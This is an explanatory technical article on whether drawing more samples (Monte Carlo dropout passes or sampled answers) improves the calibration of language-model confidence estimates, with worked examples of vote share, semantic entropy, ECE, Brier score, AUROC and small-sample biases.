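# Does drawing more samples improve the calibration of a language model's uncertainty estimates?

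## What is being sampled, and what does it mean for the result to be calibrated?

A language model is a neural network that turns a text into probabilities for what comes next. Its answers vary in reliability, so people who rely on them often want a numerical estimate of how likely each one is to be right. One way to get this estimate is repeated sampling, which means asking the model the same question many times, with something varied at random between runs, and measuring how far the results agree. The estimate can be used as a probability if the model is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right. The model is overconfident if fewer are right and underconfident if more are.

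The sample count, n, is the number of runs that go into one prediction. How a larger n can affect calibration depends on what is being sampled. Researchers use "sampling" for two very different procedures: varying the network's weights between runs, and varying its choice of words.

For example, suppose someone asks a model ten times which of Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn has the shortest day. The correct answer is Jupiter, which turns once in just under ten hours, with Saturn close behind.

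### Ten passes with random weights

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. For a multiple-choice question, a pass can yield a probability for each option. For example, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) computed the perplexity of each candidate answer, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model, and normalised the results so that they summed to one. With fixed weights, this calculation involves no randomness, so ten passes would return the same probabilities.

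Monte Carlo dropout adds the chance. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which discourages overfitting. Engineers normally disable it once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, left it on. For every pass they drew a fresh zero or one for each unit, removed the units that drew a zero, and recorded the output of what remained. Each such run is a stochastic forward pass, and the prediction is the average over n of them:

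$$\bar p(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k \mid x, \omega_i)$$

Here x is the question, k is one of the options, and ω_i is the set of weights that remain active in pass i. The predicted answer is the option with the largest average, and that average is its confidence.

Suppose the ten passes give Jupiter probabilities of 0.60, 0.45, 0.70, 0.40, 0.55, 0.65, 0.35, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70, for a mean of 0.55. Saturn averages 0.325, and the other two planets share the rest. The prediction is then Jupiter with 55% confidence.

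Dropout is only one way to draw the weights. In general, weight sampling needs a probability distribution q(ω) over possible weights, and each pass uses one draw from it. In Gal and Ghahramani's account, dropout amounts to a distribution over weight matrices whose columns are randomly set to zero. Their argument also covers variants that delete individual connections or multiply the units by random noise. The average then approximates

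$$q(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, q(\omega)\, d\omega,$$

which is the prediction one would get by averaging over every possible set of weights, each counted according to its probability. This is the sampling limit of the procedure, the value it would reach with infinitely many passes. The distance between the ten-pass average and that limit is the sampling error.

The network and its dropout settings determine the limit. In *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, Pim and Pryer (2026) keep the trained weights fixed and treat the random dropout masks as the only source of variation. They show that the average over any number of passes is an unbiased estimate of the dropout-induced mean, and that its variance falls as passes are added. This result does not relate the dropout-induced mean to how often the model's answers are right. Pim and Pryer note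 that the architecture or the dropout rate can leave dropout's uncertainty estimates miscalibrated.

The spread of the passes is a separate output. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), which compared uncertainty methods for yes-or-no classifiers, used the mean of 200 passes as the predicted probability and their standard deviation as the uncertainty about it. Gal and Ghahramani illustrated why the spread is useful by running 100 passes on an image of the digit 1 at a series of rotations. At some intermediate angles the network classified the image as a 5, but the probability it gave to that class varied enormously from pass to pass. A single pass could have returned a high probability for 5 with no sign that another mask would have given a much lower one. Calibration, as used here, concerns the mean, because only the mean is a probability of being right.

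### Ten answers with random words

The other procedure keeps the weights fixed. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens and a high one spreads the probability more evenly. Ten runs can therefore produce ten different texts. Each of these sampled generations ends in one answer, which has no probability attached and counts as a single vote.

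Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned the votes into a method. They prompted a model to write out its reasoning before answering, sampled many such reasoning texts, extracted the final answer from each and kept the one that occurred most often, the plurality answer:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}(a_i = a)$$

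The symbol **1** equals one when the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. With 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B correctly answered 74.4% of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K collection, compared with 56.5% when it wrote a single answer and always chose the most likely token. In the same experiments, the percentage of samples that agreed with the most common answer was highly correlated with accuracy, so the team proposed using that percentage as an uncertainty estimate.

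That percentage is the vote share, or agreement. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, define it as

$$\text{vote share} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(a_i = \hat a).$$

If seven of the ten runs end in Jupiter, two in Saturn and one in Earth, the plurality answer is Jupiter and the vote share is 0.7.

This 0.7 and the 0.55 from dropout can't be compared directly, because the first is a share of votes and the second is an average of probabilities. Jupiter had the largest probability in eight of the ten dropout passes, so counting winners would have given 0.8. Averaging gave 0.55 because it takes into account how narrow the margins were, which a vote ignores. Dropout also needs access to the inside of the network, while voting needs only the output, which let Lyu and colleagues apply it to commercial models such as GPT-4.

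Why sample votes at all, when a model can report option probabilities in one pass? For a model that answers immediately with a single letter, there is little reason to: the pass gives the exact probability of each letter, and ten draws give a rough copy of it. Reasoning changes the situation. The probability of ending at answer a is then a sum over every reasoning text r that could lead there,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x),$$

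and nobody can list all the texts. Sampling does the sum approximately. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes the same point for large output spaces in general: checking calibration does not require enumerating every possible output, since repeated sampling approximates the distribution of answers.

In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain that the vote share estimates max π_k, the probability of the model's most likely answer, where π_k is the probability that one run ends in answer k. They call this "an agreement quantity, not a correctness quantity", since a model can reach a value of one and be wrong on every sample.

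Their definition also fixes the prompt and the sampling settings, which matters when comparing studies. The 2022 self-consistency experiments sampled PaLM at a temperature of 0.7, while Lyu and colleagues used 0.4 throughout their main tests. Answer probabilities change with temperature, so a vote share depends on the settings as well as the model, and the same model can have different sampling limits on the same question in the two set-ups.

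### Answers that mean the same thing

Without the four options, the votes are harder to count because runs can word the same answer differently. Of ten runs, four might return "Jupiter", two "It is Jupiter", one "The planet Jupiter", two "Saturn" and one "Earth". If only identical strings count as the same answer, the top answer has a share of 0.4.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group such answers by meaning before measuring anything. Two answers go into the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement. They then compute the entropy of the clusters, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

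$$SE = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

The probability P(c) of a cluster comes from the model's token probabilities or, where those are unavailable, from the fraction of answers that fall into it. For the planet example, the fractions are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.80. Without the grouping it would be 1.47, because different phrasings of the same answer would count as separate answers. The semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing and ln 10, about 2.30, if all ten had different meanings.

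Semantic entropy estimates how widely the model's answers scatter over meanings. It is not a probability, so researchers must convert a value such as 0.80 before comparing it with the frequency of correct answers. For calibration, they therefore tend to use the share of sampled answers in the largest cluster, where a cluster is a group of answers with the same meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) treats the model plus the grouping step as a classifier whose classes are meanings. The classifier's prediction is the most probable class and its confidence is that class's probability, so the usual definition of calibration applies.

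The grouping can wrongly separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which a model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave the year and sometimes the full date. The clustering counted these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, found that standard tools often fail to match "20" with "twenty", and converted all numbers to digits before clustering. Drawing more samples does not remove these mistakes, which lower the vote share and raise the entropy even though the model's answers have not changed.

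Studies also differ in which answer they mark as right or wrong. Farquhar and colleagues computed the entropy from ten answers and marked a separate one, generated at the low temperature of 0.1. Lamb and colleagues marked the answer from the most confident cluster, so that the confidence estimate applied to the answer being marked. In their tests, entropy generally separated right answers from wrong ones better this way than when they marked a separate low-temperature answer.

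### Checking confidence against the truth

Calibration is a property of many predictions together. One answer at 70% confidence is right or wrong, and neither outcome refutes the 70%. The measures below all take a set of N questions and need two numbers for each: the confidence c_j in the chosen answer, and r_j, which is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Accuracy uses only the second:

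$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

A model is perfectly calibrated if P(r = 1 | c) = c at every confidence level c, where r = 1 means the answer is correct. Ten invented predictions, each using the vote share from ten samples as its confidence, are enough to illustrate how to measure a model's distance from perfect calibration.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy in group | Gap |
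|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.40 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.6. The average confidence is 0.71.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin B_m by its size:

$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

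With ten bins of equal width, each row of the table falls in its own bin, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.15. More than half of that comes from two predictions. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With only two bins, split at 0.5, the middle group's slight underconfidence cancels part of the top group's overconfidence, and the ECE of the same ten predictions drops to 0.11. Lyu and colleagues made the Brier score their main measure because of this sensitivity. Lamb and colleagues used bins but put the same number of predictions in each, which avoids nearly empty bins.

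A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. For the ten predictions, the point at (0.4, 0) is far below the diagonal, the one at (0.6, 0.67) is just above it, and the one at (0.9, 0.8) is a little below it.

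The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}(c_j - r_j)^2$$

The four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, the two right answers add 0.16 each and the wrong one adds 0.36. The two wrong answers at 0.4 add 0.16 each. The total is 1.85, and dividing by the ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.185. Lower is better, and someone who gave 50% to everything would score 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities.

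Lamb and colleagues write the Brier score as the sum of a calibration term, which is the squared distance between confidence and the true chance of being right, and a refinement term, which is the variation in outcomes that remains even when that chance is known. For the three confidence groups in the table, the calibration term is 0.038 and the refinement term is 0.147. Correcting the confidence in each group could remove the calibration term, but reducing the refinement term would require confidence scores that better separate right answers from wrong ones.

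AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that separation, which is also called discrimination. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$AUROC = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs and ties in six. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is 19/24, or 0.79. Random scores would average 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.79 but ruin the calibration. AUROC therefore works for semantic entropy, which provides only a ranking. Farquhar and colleagues report an average of 0.790 for their method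 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, against 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping by meaning. Those figures don't show whether any confidence derived from the same samples would be calibrated.

### The same answers with different confidence

The accuracy formula does not contain c, so a change in confidence affects accuracy only if a different option becomes the largest. Jupiter's average could fall from 0.55 to 0.40 or rise to 0.95, and accuracy would stay the same as long as Saturn's average remained lower.

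Here are ten questions, six of them answered correctly, with the same confidence on every answer:

| Confidence on each answer | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The uncertainty estimates in the upper row are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling good answers from bad. The lower row has the same answers, and its estimates are just as useless for ranking them, but they also have a large calibration error.

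Huang and colleagues measured the effect in real models. They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on a collection of instructions, once with ordinary training and once with label smoothing, which trains the model towards targets that leave a little probability on the wrong options. They then tested it on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 42 languages. Accuracy was almost the same, at 0.372 with ordinary training and 0.370 with smoothing, but calibration error was 0.317 with ordinary training and 0.044 with smoothing. In the tuned models' reliability diagrams for Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, the points move to the right, towards higher confidence, but stay at the same height.

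## How quickly does sampling error shrink as samples are added?

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample count. The first few samples therefore help a great deal, and each later one helps less. To derive the rule, let p be the probability that one run of the model ends in Jupiter, and let X_i be 1 if run i ends in Jupiter and 0 if it doesn't. The mean of X_i is p. Squaring a zero or a one changes nothing, so the mean of X_i² is also p, and the variance of a single vote is

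$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = E[X_i^2] - E[X_i]^2 = p - p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Runs of a fixed model on a fixed prompt are independent, because the software draws new tokens each time and carries nothing over. The variances of independent quantities add, so the total of n votes has variance np(1−p). Dividing the total by n to get a frequency divides the variance by n²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_n) = \frac{p(1-p)}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

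The standard error is the typical distance between the sampled frequency and p. For p = 0.7 it takes these values:

| Sample count n | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.458 |
| 5 | 0.205 |
| 10 | 0.145 |
| 20 | 0.102 |
| 50 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 0.046 |

In repeated sets of ten answers from the same model, Jupiter gets five votes about 10% of the time and nine votes about 10% of the time. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The error falls from 0.205 at n = 5 to 0.102 at n = 20, and halving it again takes 80 samples.

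Identifying the most likely answer usually takes fewer samples than estimating its frequency precisely. If a model answers Jupiter with probability 0.7 and Saturn with probability 0.3, Saturn is the majority answer 16% of the time with five samples and less than 3% of the time with 21, while the standard error of the estimated frequency only halves. More samples are needed when the probabilities are closer. At 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely answer is still the majority about a third of the time with 21 samples.

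For Monte Carlo dropout, the variance of a single pass replaces p(1−p), and Pim and Pryer show that dividing it by n gives the variance of the average. The ten Jupiter probabilities from the dropout example have a variance of 0.015, so their mean has a standard error of 0.039. Votes at p = 0.7 would need 140 runs to be that precise, because each vote is either zero or one, while the dropout passes all fell between 0.35 and 0.70. Pim and Pryer also measured the rate on small networks trained to solve differential equations. On logarithmic axes, the variance of their estimates fell with a slope between −0.98 and −1.00, close to the theoretical value of −1.

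In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) studied sampling error in classifiers that output a mean and a variance for each raw score. The software draws random scores from that distribution, converts each draw to probabilities and averages them. Using 100,000 draws as the reference, they found that it took at least 100 draws before sampling error stopped changing the predicted class. They tested only a few score distributions, so 100 is only a rough guide.

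### Multilevel Monte Carlo dropout

Pim and Pryer tried to get more precision from a fixed number of passes. They started from multilevel Monte Carlo, a method from physical simulation, where a run on a coarse grid takes little computation but is biased. Engineers do many coarse runs, then a few paired coarse and fine runs to estimate and remove the bias. In standard cases, this reduces the computation needed to reach an error ε from order ε⁻³ to order ε⁻², so halving the error takes four times the computation instead of eight.

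In the dropout version, the levels are averages over different numbers of passes, such as 4, 8 and 16. The estimate adds up three parts, each averaged over many repetitions:

$$\overline{Y_4} + \overline{(Y_8 - Y_4)} + \overline{(Y_{16} - Y_8)}$$

Y₄ is an average over four passes, and Y₈ reuses those four and adds four more. Sharing the passes keeps the differences small.

This saves no compute when estimating the mean prediction. A four-pass average is already unbiased, so the differences have a mean of zero and add only noise. When 1,000 passes are divided optimally over this ladder, Pim and Pryer's formulas give a variance 5.8 times that of a plain average of 1,000 passes, about the same as averaging 172 passes. No other ladder can beat the plain average, because equal weights give the smallest variance of any unbiased weighted average of independent passes. Pim and Pryer report efficiency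 gains at matched compute, but their fixed-compute experiments compare ways of dividing 1,000 passes among the levels, not the multilevel estimate against the plain average. The compute that plain dropout sampling needs for error ε already scales as ε⁻², the rate multilevel methods reach in simulation.

### The error that remains

A user wants to know t, the chance that the answer is right, and the sampled frequency differs from t for two reasons:

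$$\hat p_n - t = (\hat p_n - p) + (p - t)$$

The first bracket is sampling error. The second is the model's own error, the distance between how often it gives the answer and how often such answers are right. Sampling error is zero on average, so the mean squared error is

$$E\big[(\hat p_n - t)^2\big] = \frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (p-t)^2,$$

and n appears only in the sampling term. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer 70% of the time on a set of questions where that answer is right half the time. The typical error is 0.247 with ten samples and 0.205 with 100, and it can never go below 0.2.

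The samples in the derivation are independent only conditional on the model and the prompt. To someone who doesn't know p, ten answers of Jupiter make an eleventh more likely, because all the runs use the same weights. If those weights favour a wrong answer, further runs will mostly repeat it.

In one experiment, Pim and Pryer trained a dropout network on a problem with built-in random variation and a known mean and standard deviation. When they increased the number of passes from ten to 10,000, the estimated mean converged to the true one. The estimated standard deviation became much less noisy but converged to the wrong values, which they attribute to the network rather than the sampling.

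The standard error measures how precisely sampling has estimated the model's output probability, which is easily confused with uncertainty about the answer. With 10,000 sampled answers and p = 0.7, the standard error is below 0.005, so we know to within about half a percentage point that the model gives Jupiter 70% of the time. We don't know with that precision whether Jupiter is right. Dropout can cause the same confusion, because each pass returns a probability and people naturally report a mean with an error bar. In the planet example, the standard deviation across passes is 0.12, and running more passes only makes the estimate of that number more precise. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by √n, so it falls to 0.001 after 10,000 passes. The error bar in "0.55 ± 0.001" would describe how precisely the mean was estimated, not how uncertain the answer is.

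Switching dropout off reduces the standard error to zero even though the network has learned nothing new, so a low standard error doesn't show that the network knows more. Pim and Pryer used 10,000 passes per estimate and found that the variance of their estimates fell towards zero as they lowered the dropout rate.

### Two biases in small samples

The standard error describes scatter that is as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. Small samples also bias the vote share and the entropy, each in the direction that makes the model appear more certain than it is.

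If someone picks Jupiter in advance and counts its votes, the frequency equals p on average at any sample count. The vote share is different, because it belongs to whichever answer came out on top, and chance helps to decide which one does. At n = 1 the only answer is also the plurality answer, so the vote share is always 1. For a model choosing between two answers, the expected vote share is as follows:

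| Sample count n | Probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5 | 0.746 | 0.688 |
| 10 | 0.712 | 0.623 |
| 20 | 0.702 | 0.588 |
| 50 | 0.700 | 0.556 |
| 100 | 0.700 | 0.540 |
| Sampling limit | 0.700 | 0.500 |

The bias is almost gone by n = 20 when one answer is much more likely than the others, but it is still 0.04 at n = 100 when the leading answers are equally likely. The vote share is therefore most inflated on questions where the model is evenly split. The expected vote share never rises as n grows, so drawing more answers tends to lower the reported confidence even though the model has not changed. Whether the lower figure is closer to the accuracy depends on the model.

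Entropy estimates err in the opposite direction. The usual one, called the plug-in estimate, puts the observed frequencies straight into the entropy formula. If the model's probabilities for Jupiter, Saturn and Earth are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the true entropy is 0.80, but the plug-in estimate from ten answers averages 0.69. This is partly because rare answers may not have appeared yet. Ten runs miss Earth 35% of the time, and the estimate then gives Earth a probability of zero. The shortfall can be much larger when there are many possible answers. A model that spreads its answers evenly over 50 meanings has an entropy of 3.91, but the plug-in estimate from ten answers can't exceed ln 10, or 2.30.

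### Correcting the entropy for unseen answers

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the few animals they catch. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts ecologists' methods to estimate a language model's semantic alphabet size, which is the number of different meanings the model could give in reply to a prompt, including those that have not appeared in the samples.

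One standard correction, the Good-Turing estimate, relies on answers that occur exactly once. If many answers are one-offs, there are probably more to come. With f₁ one-offs among n answers, the estimated coverage, meaning the probability that belongs to answers already seen, is

$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Chao and Shen, two statisticians who worked on species counts, used the coverage to adjust the entropy:

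$$\hat H = -\sum_{i} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \,\ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1 - (1 - \hat C \hat p_i)^n}$$

The numerator is the ordinary entropy term with each share reduced to leave room for unseen answers. The denominator is the chance that an answer with that share appears at least once in n draws. Dividing by it gives rare answers extra weight to account for similar ones that the sample missed. Seven votes for Jupiter, two for Saturn and one for Earth give a coverage of 0.9 and an adjusted entropy of 1.00, up from 0.80. If the model has no fourth answer and its probabilities match those votes, the adjusted entropy is too high, but the correction is meant to work on average over many questions.

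The Good-Turing estimate fails when all ten answers differ, because the coverage is then zero, and it makes no correction when every answer appears at least twice. McCabe and colleagues combined it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on a language-inference model's probabilities that one answer implies another. Their hybrid uses the larger estimate, or the second alone when all the answers differ.

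They tested it with ten answers per question on five open models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so they used as the reference the value from 100 answers, weighted by the model's token probabilities. The table gives the range of mean squared errors across the five models.

| Questions | Plug-in | Chao-Shen with Good-Turing | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.09 to 0.68 | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0.06 to 0.45 |
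| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.18 to 1.43 | 0.15 to 0.91 | 0.12 to 0.75 |
| POTATO (several right answers each) | 0.35 to 1.91 | 0.29 to 1.58 | 0.24 to 0.73 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 1.64 to 2.04 | 0.96 to 1.31 | 0.69 to 0.83 |

The hybrid had the lowest error for all 20 pairs of model and question set. The gain was largest on the biomedical questions, where the hybrid's error was less than half that of the plug-in estimate. Using token probabilities instead of vote counts did not remove the bias, because answers that are never sampled contribute no token probabilities either. The reference is probably slightly too low for the same reason, although McCabe and colleagues found that new batches of ten answers added little information well before the hundredth answer.

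The correction can also cause large errors. On three POTATO questions, one of the models produced an extremely rare answer within its first ten. This led the hybrid to predict many more rare answers, and even with 100 answers its estimate was ten times too high.

McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, replaced the count of one-offs with an equation. Let m be the missing mass, the total probability of all unseen answers. They shrink the observed shares by a factor of 1 − m and divide m evenly among ν unseen answers, where ν is itself an estimate. A model with those probabilities would leave some expected amount unseen in n draws, and m has to equal that amount:

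$$m = (1-m)\sum_i \hat p_i\big(1-(1-m)\hat p_i\big)^n + m\Big(1-\frac{m}{\nu}\Big)^n$$

If we assume one unseen answer for the planet votes, the solution is m = 0.095, close to the Good-Turing figure of 0.1. The rest of the calculation follows Chao and Shen.

McCabe and Huang compared each estimate with the true entropy in simulations with ten draws from 72 known distributions. When the possible answers were equally likely and outnumbered the draws, the typical error was 1.39 for the plug-in estimate and 0.49 for SENECA. When there were no more possible answers than draws, the errors were 0.33 and 0.25. SENECA had the lowest average error in all eight families of distributions whenever the possible answers outnumbered the draws.

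Better entropy estimates have helped less with spotting wrong answers. McCabe and Huang tested five language models on six question sets and pooled the AUROC scores. SENECA and four older corrections all beat the plug-in estimate, but these five methods differed from one another by at most about 0.00055. In earlier experiments by McCabe and colleagues, the hybrid entropy ranked fourth or fifth of eleven methods, while the plug-in estimate ranked between seventh and last. The estimated number of meanings, without any entropy calculation, ranked at least as high as the hybrid entropy. All of these experiments tested how well the estimates rank answers, not how well calibrated they are.

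When all ten answers agree, SENECA estimates the missing mass as zero, so the entropy also stays at zero. A model that gives one answer 80% of the time will produce ten matching answers about 11% of the time, and no correction based on the votes alone can distinguish those cases from the output of a model that always gives the same answer.

### When sampling error is the only fault

More samples help calibration most when the estimate they converge to is already well calibrated. Suppose a dropout network answers 80% of a group of questions correctly. Every pass on a given question picks the same answer, but with a confidence of either 0.99 or 0.61, each equally likely. The average confidence approaches 0.80 as passes are added, so the limit is perfectly calibrated.

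With one pass, half the predictions have confidence 0.99 and half have 0.61. Both groups are right 80% of the time, both are off by 0.19, and the ECE is 0.19. With two passes, a quarter of the averages are 0.99, a quarter are 0.61 and half are exactly 0.80. Only the outer groups are miscalibrated, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095. Continuing in the same way, with a separate bin for each possible average:

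| Passes n | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.190 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.071 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 0.037 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 0.019 | 0.8 |
| Sampling limit | 0 | 0.8 |

From n = 4 onwards, each fourfold increase in n roughly halves the ECE, as the square-root law predicts. Accuracy can't change, because the selected answer is the same in every pass.

Weather forecasters have known a version of this effect for decades. They run a weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and use the fraction of runs in this ensemble that produce rain as the probability of rain. In *Measures of skill and value of ensemble prediction systems*, Richardson (2001) showed that small ensembles tilt the reliability diagram clockwise, meaning that events given a high probability happen less often than forecast and events given a low probability happen more often.

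Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, isolated the cause with 200,000 artificial forecasts. They drew the ensemble members and the actual outcome from the same distribution, so the forecasts were perfectly reliable. The reliability curve still flattened as they reduced the ensemble from 250 members towards 11. The average forecast probability stayed at about 25%, matching how often the event happened. Spaeth and Roberts attribute the flattening to regression to the mean, because the highest forecasts are partly high by chance, and that chance doesn't affect the outcome.

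The size of the effect follows from the variance of a frequency. Let π be the true probability on a given day. A straight line fitted to the reliability diagram of a perfectly reliable system has the slope

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi) + E[\pi(1-\pi)]/n}.$$

The numerator is the real variation between days, and the extra term in the denominator is the sampling noise. If π is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and one, the slope is n/(n+2), or 0.83 for ten members and 0.98 for a hundred. With ten members, rain then follows 92% of the time when all of them predict it and 8% of the time when none do. In the dropout example, every question has the same true chance of being answered correctly, so the line is flat at any finite n. The ECE still falls as n grows, because the points on the line move closer to 0.80.

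Spaeth and Roberts warn that when an ensemble is small, a flattened curve does not prove that the forecasting system is bad. The same caution applies to a language model tested with five or ten samples per question. Their employer, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), considers sampling uncertainty not negligible at the ensemble sizes used in daily forecasting. Leutbecher (2017), in *Ensemble size*, cites another of Richardson's results, that the Brier score of a reliable ensemble with M members is (1 + 1/M) times its limit as M grows.

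These weather results assume that the truth behaves like one more member of the ensemble. For a language model, the right answer would have to behave like one more sample from the model, and drawing more samples doesn't make this true. Suppose the dropout network had been right on 50% of the questions instead of 80%. Both 0.99 and 0.61 would then be too high, and so would every average of them. The ECE would be 0.30 regardless of the number of passes.

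## Can more samples worsen calibration while accuracy stays the same?

Yes, each added pass can move the confidence further from the accuracy while the number of right answers stays the same. An artificial example small enough to check by hand proves this.

Suppose a dropout network answers questions with six options, A to F. The right answer is A on half of the questions and B on the other half. Each pass gives a probability of 0.5 to either A or B, chosen at random with equal chance regardless of which is right, and 0.1 to each of the other five options.

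With one pass, the network answers A or B with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so the ECE is zero.

With three passes, all three favour the same option a quarter of the time, and that option's average is still 0.5. Otherwise they split two to one, so the option favoured twice averages (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3 = 0.367 and the other averages 0.233. The mean confidence is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.367 = 0.4. Accuracy is 0.5 at both confidence levels, because the answer is still A or B and the coin tosses are unrelated to which is right. The predictions at 0.367 are underconfident by 0.133, and the ECE is 0.75 × 0.133 = 0.1.

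With five passes, the split is 5–0 with probability 1/16, 4–1 with probability 5/16 and 3–2 with probability 10/16. The respective confidences are 0.5, 0.42 and 0.34, their weighted mean is 0.375, and the ECE is 0.125. In general, if k of the n passes favour A, A's average is 0.1 + 0.4k/n. As n grows, k/n approaches one half, so the averages for A and B both approach 0.3 and the ECE approaches 0.2. A and B tie in the limit, and sometimes at even n, but any way of breaking the tie without knowing the answer is right half the time.

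The Brier score used so far compares the confidence in the chosen answer with whether that answer was right. The multiclass version adds up the squared errors of all the options:

$$BS_{\text{multi}} = \sum_k \big(\bar p(k) - y_k\big)^2$$

Here y_k is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Suppose A is right. One pass gives A a probability of either 0.5 or 0.1, with mean 0.3 and variance 0.04, so the average over n passes has variance 0.04/n. The expected squared distance of that average from 1 is 0.7² + 0.04/n. For B, whose target is 0, the expected squared distance is 0.3² + 0.04/n. The other four options add 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The total is 0.62 + 0.08/n, which falls as n grows. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right option, falls too.

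| Passes n | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier, chosen answer | Brier, multiclass | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.700 | 1.498 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.263 | 0.647 | 1.296 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.268 | 0.636 | 1.255 |
| 101 | 0.5 | 0.316 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.621 | 1.206 |
| Sampling limit | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.290 | 0.620 | 1.204 |

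### Why confidence falls and accuracy does not

Accuracy depends only on which option has the largest average, while disagreement between passes lowers the average itself. Let k* be the option that comes out on top after averaging. No pass can give k* more than it gives its own favourite, so

$$\max_k \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(k^*) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k p_i(k).$$

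The confidence of the averaged prediction is therefore never higher than the average confidence of the single passes. The two are equal only if k* has the highest probability, or is tied for the highest, in every pass.

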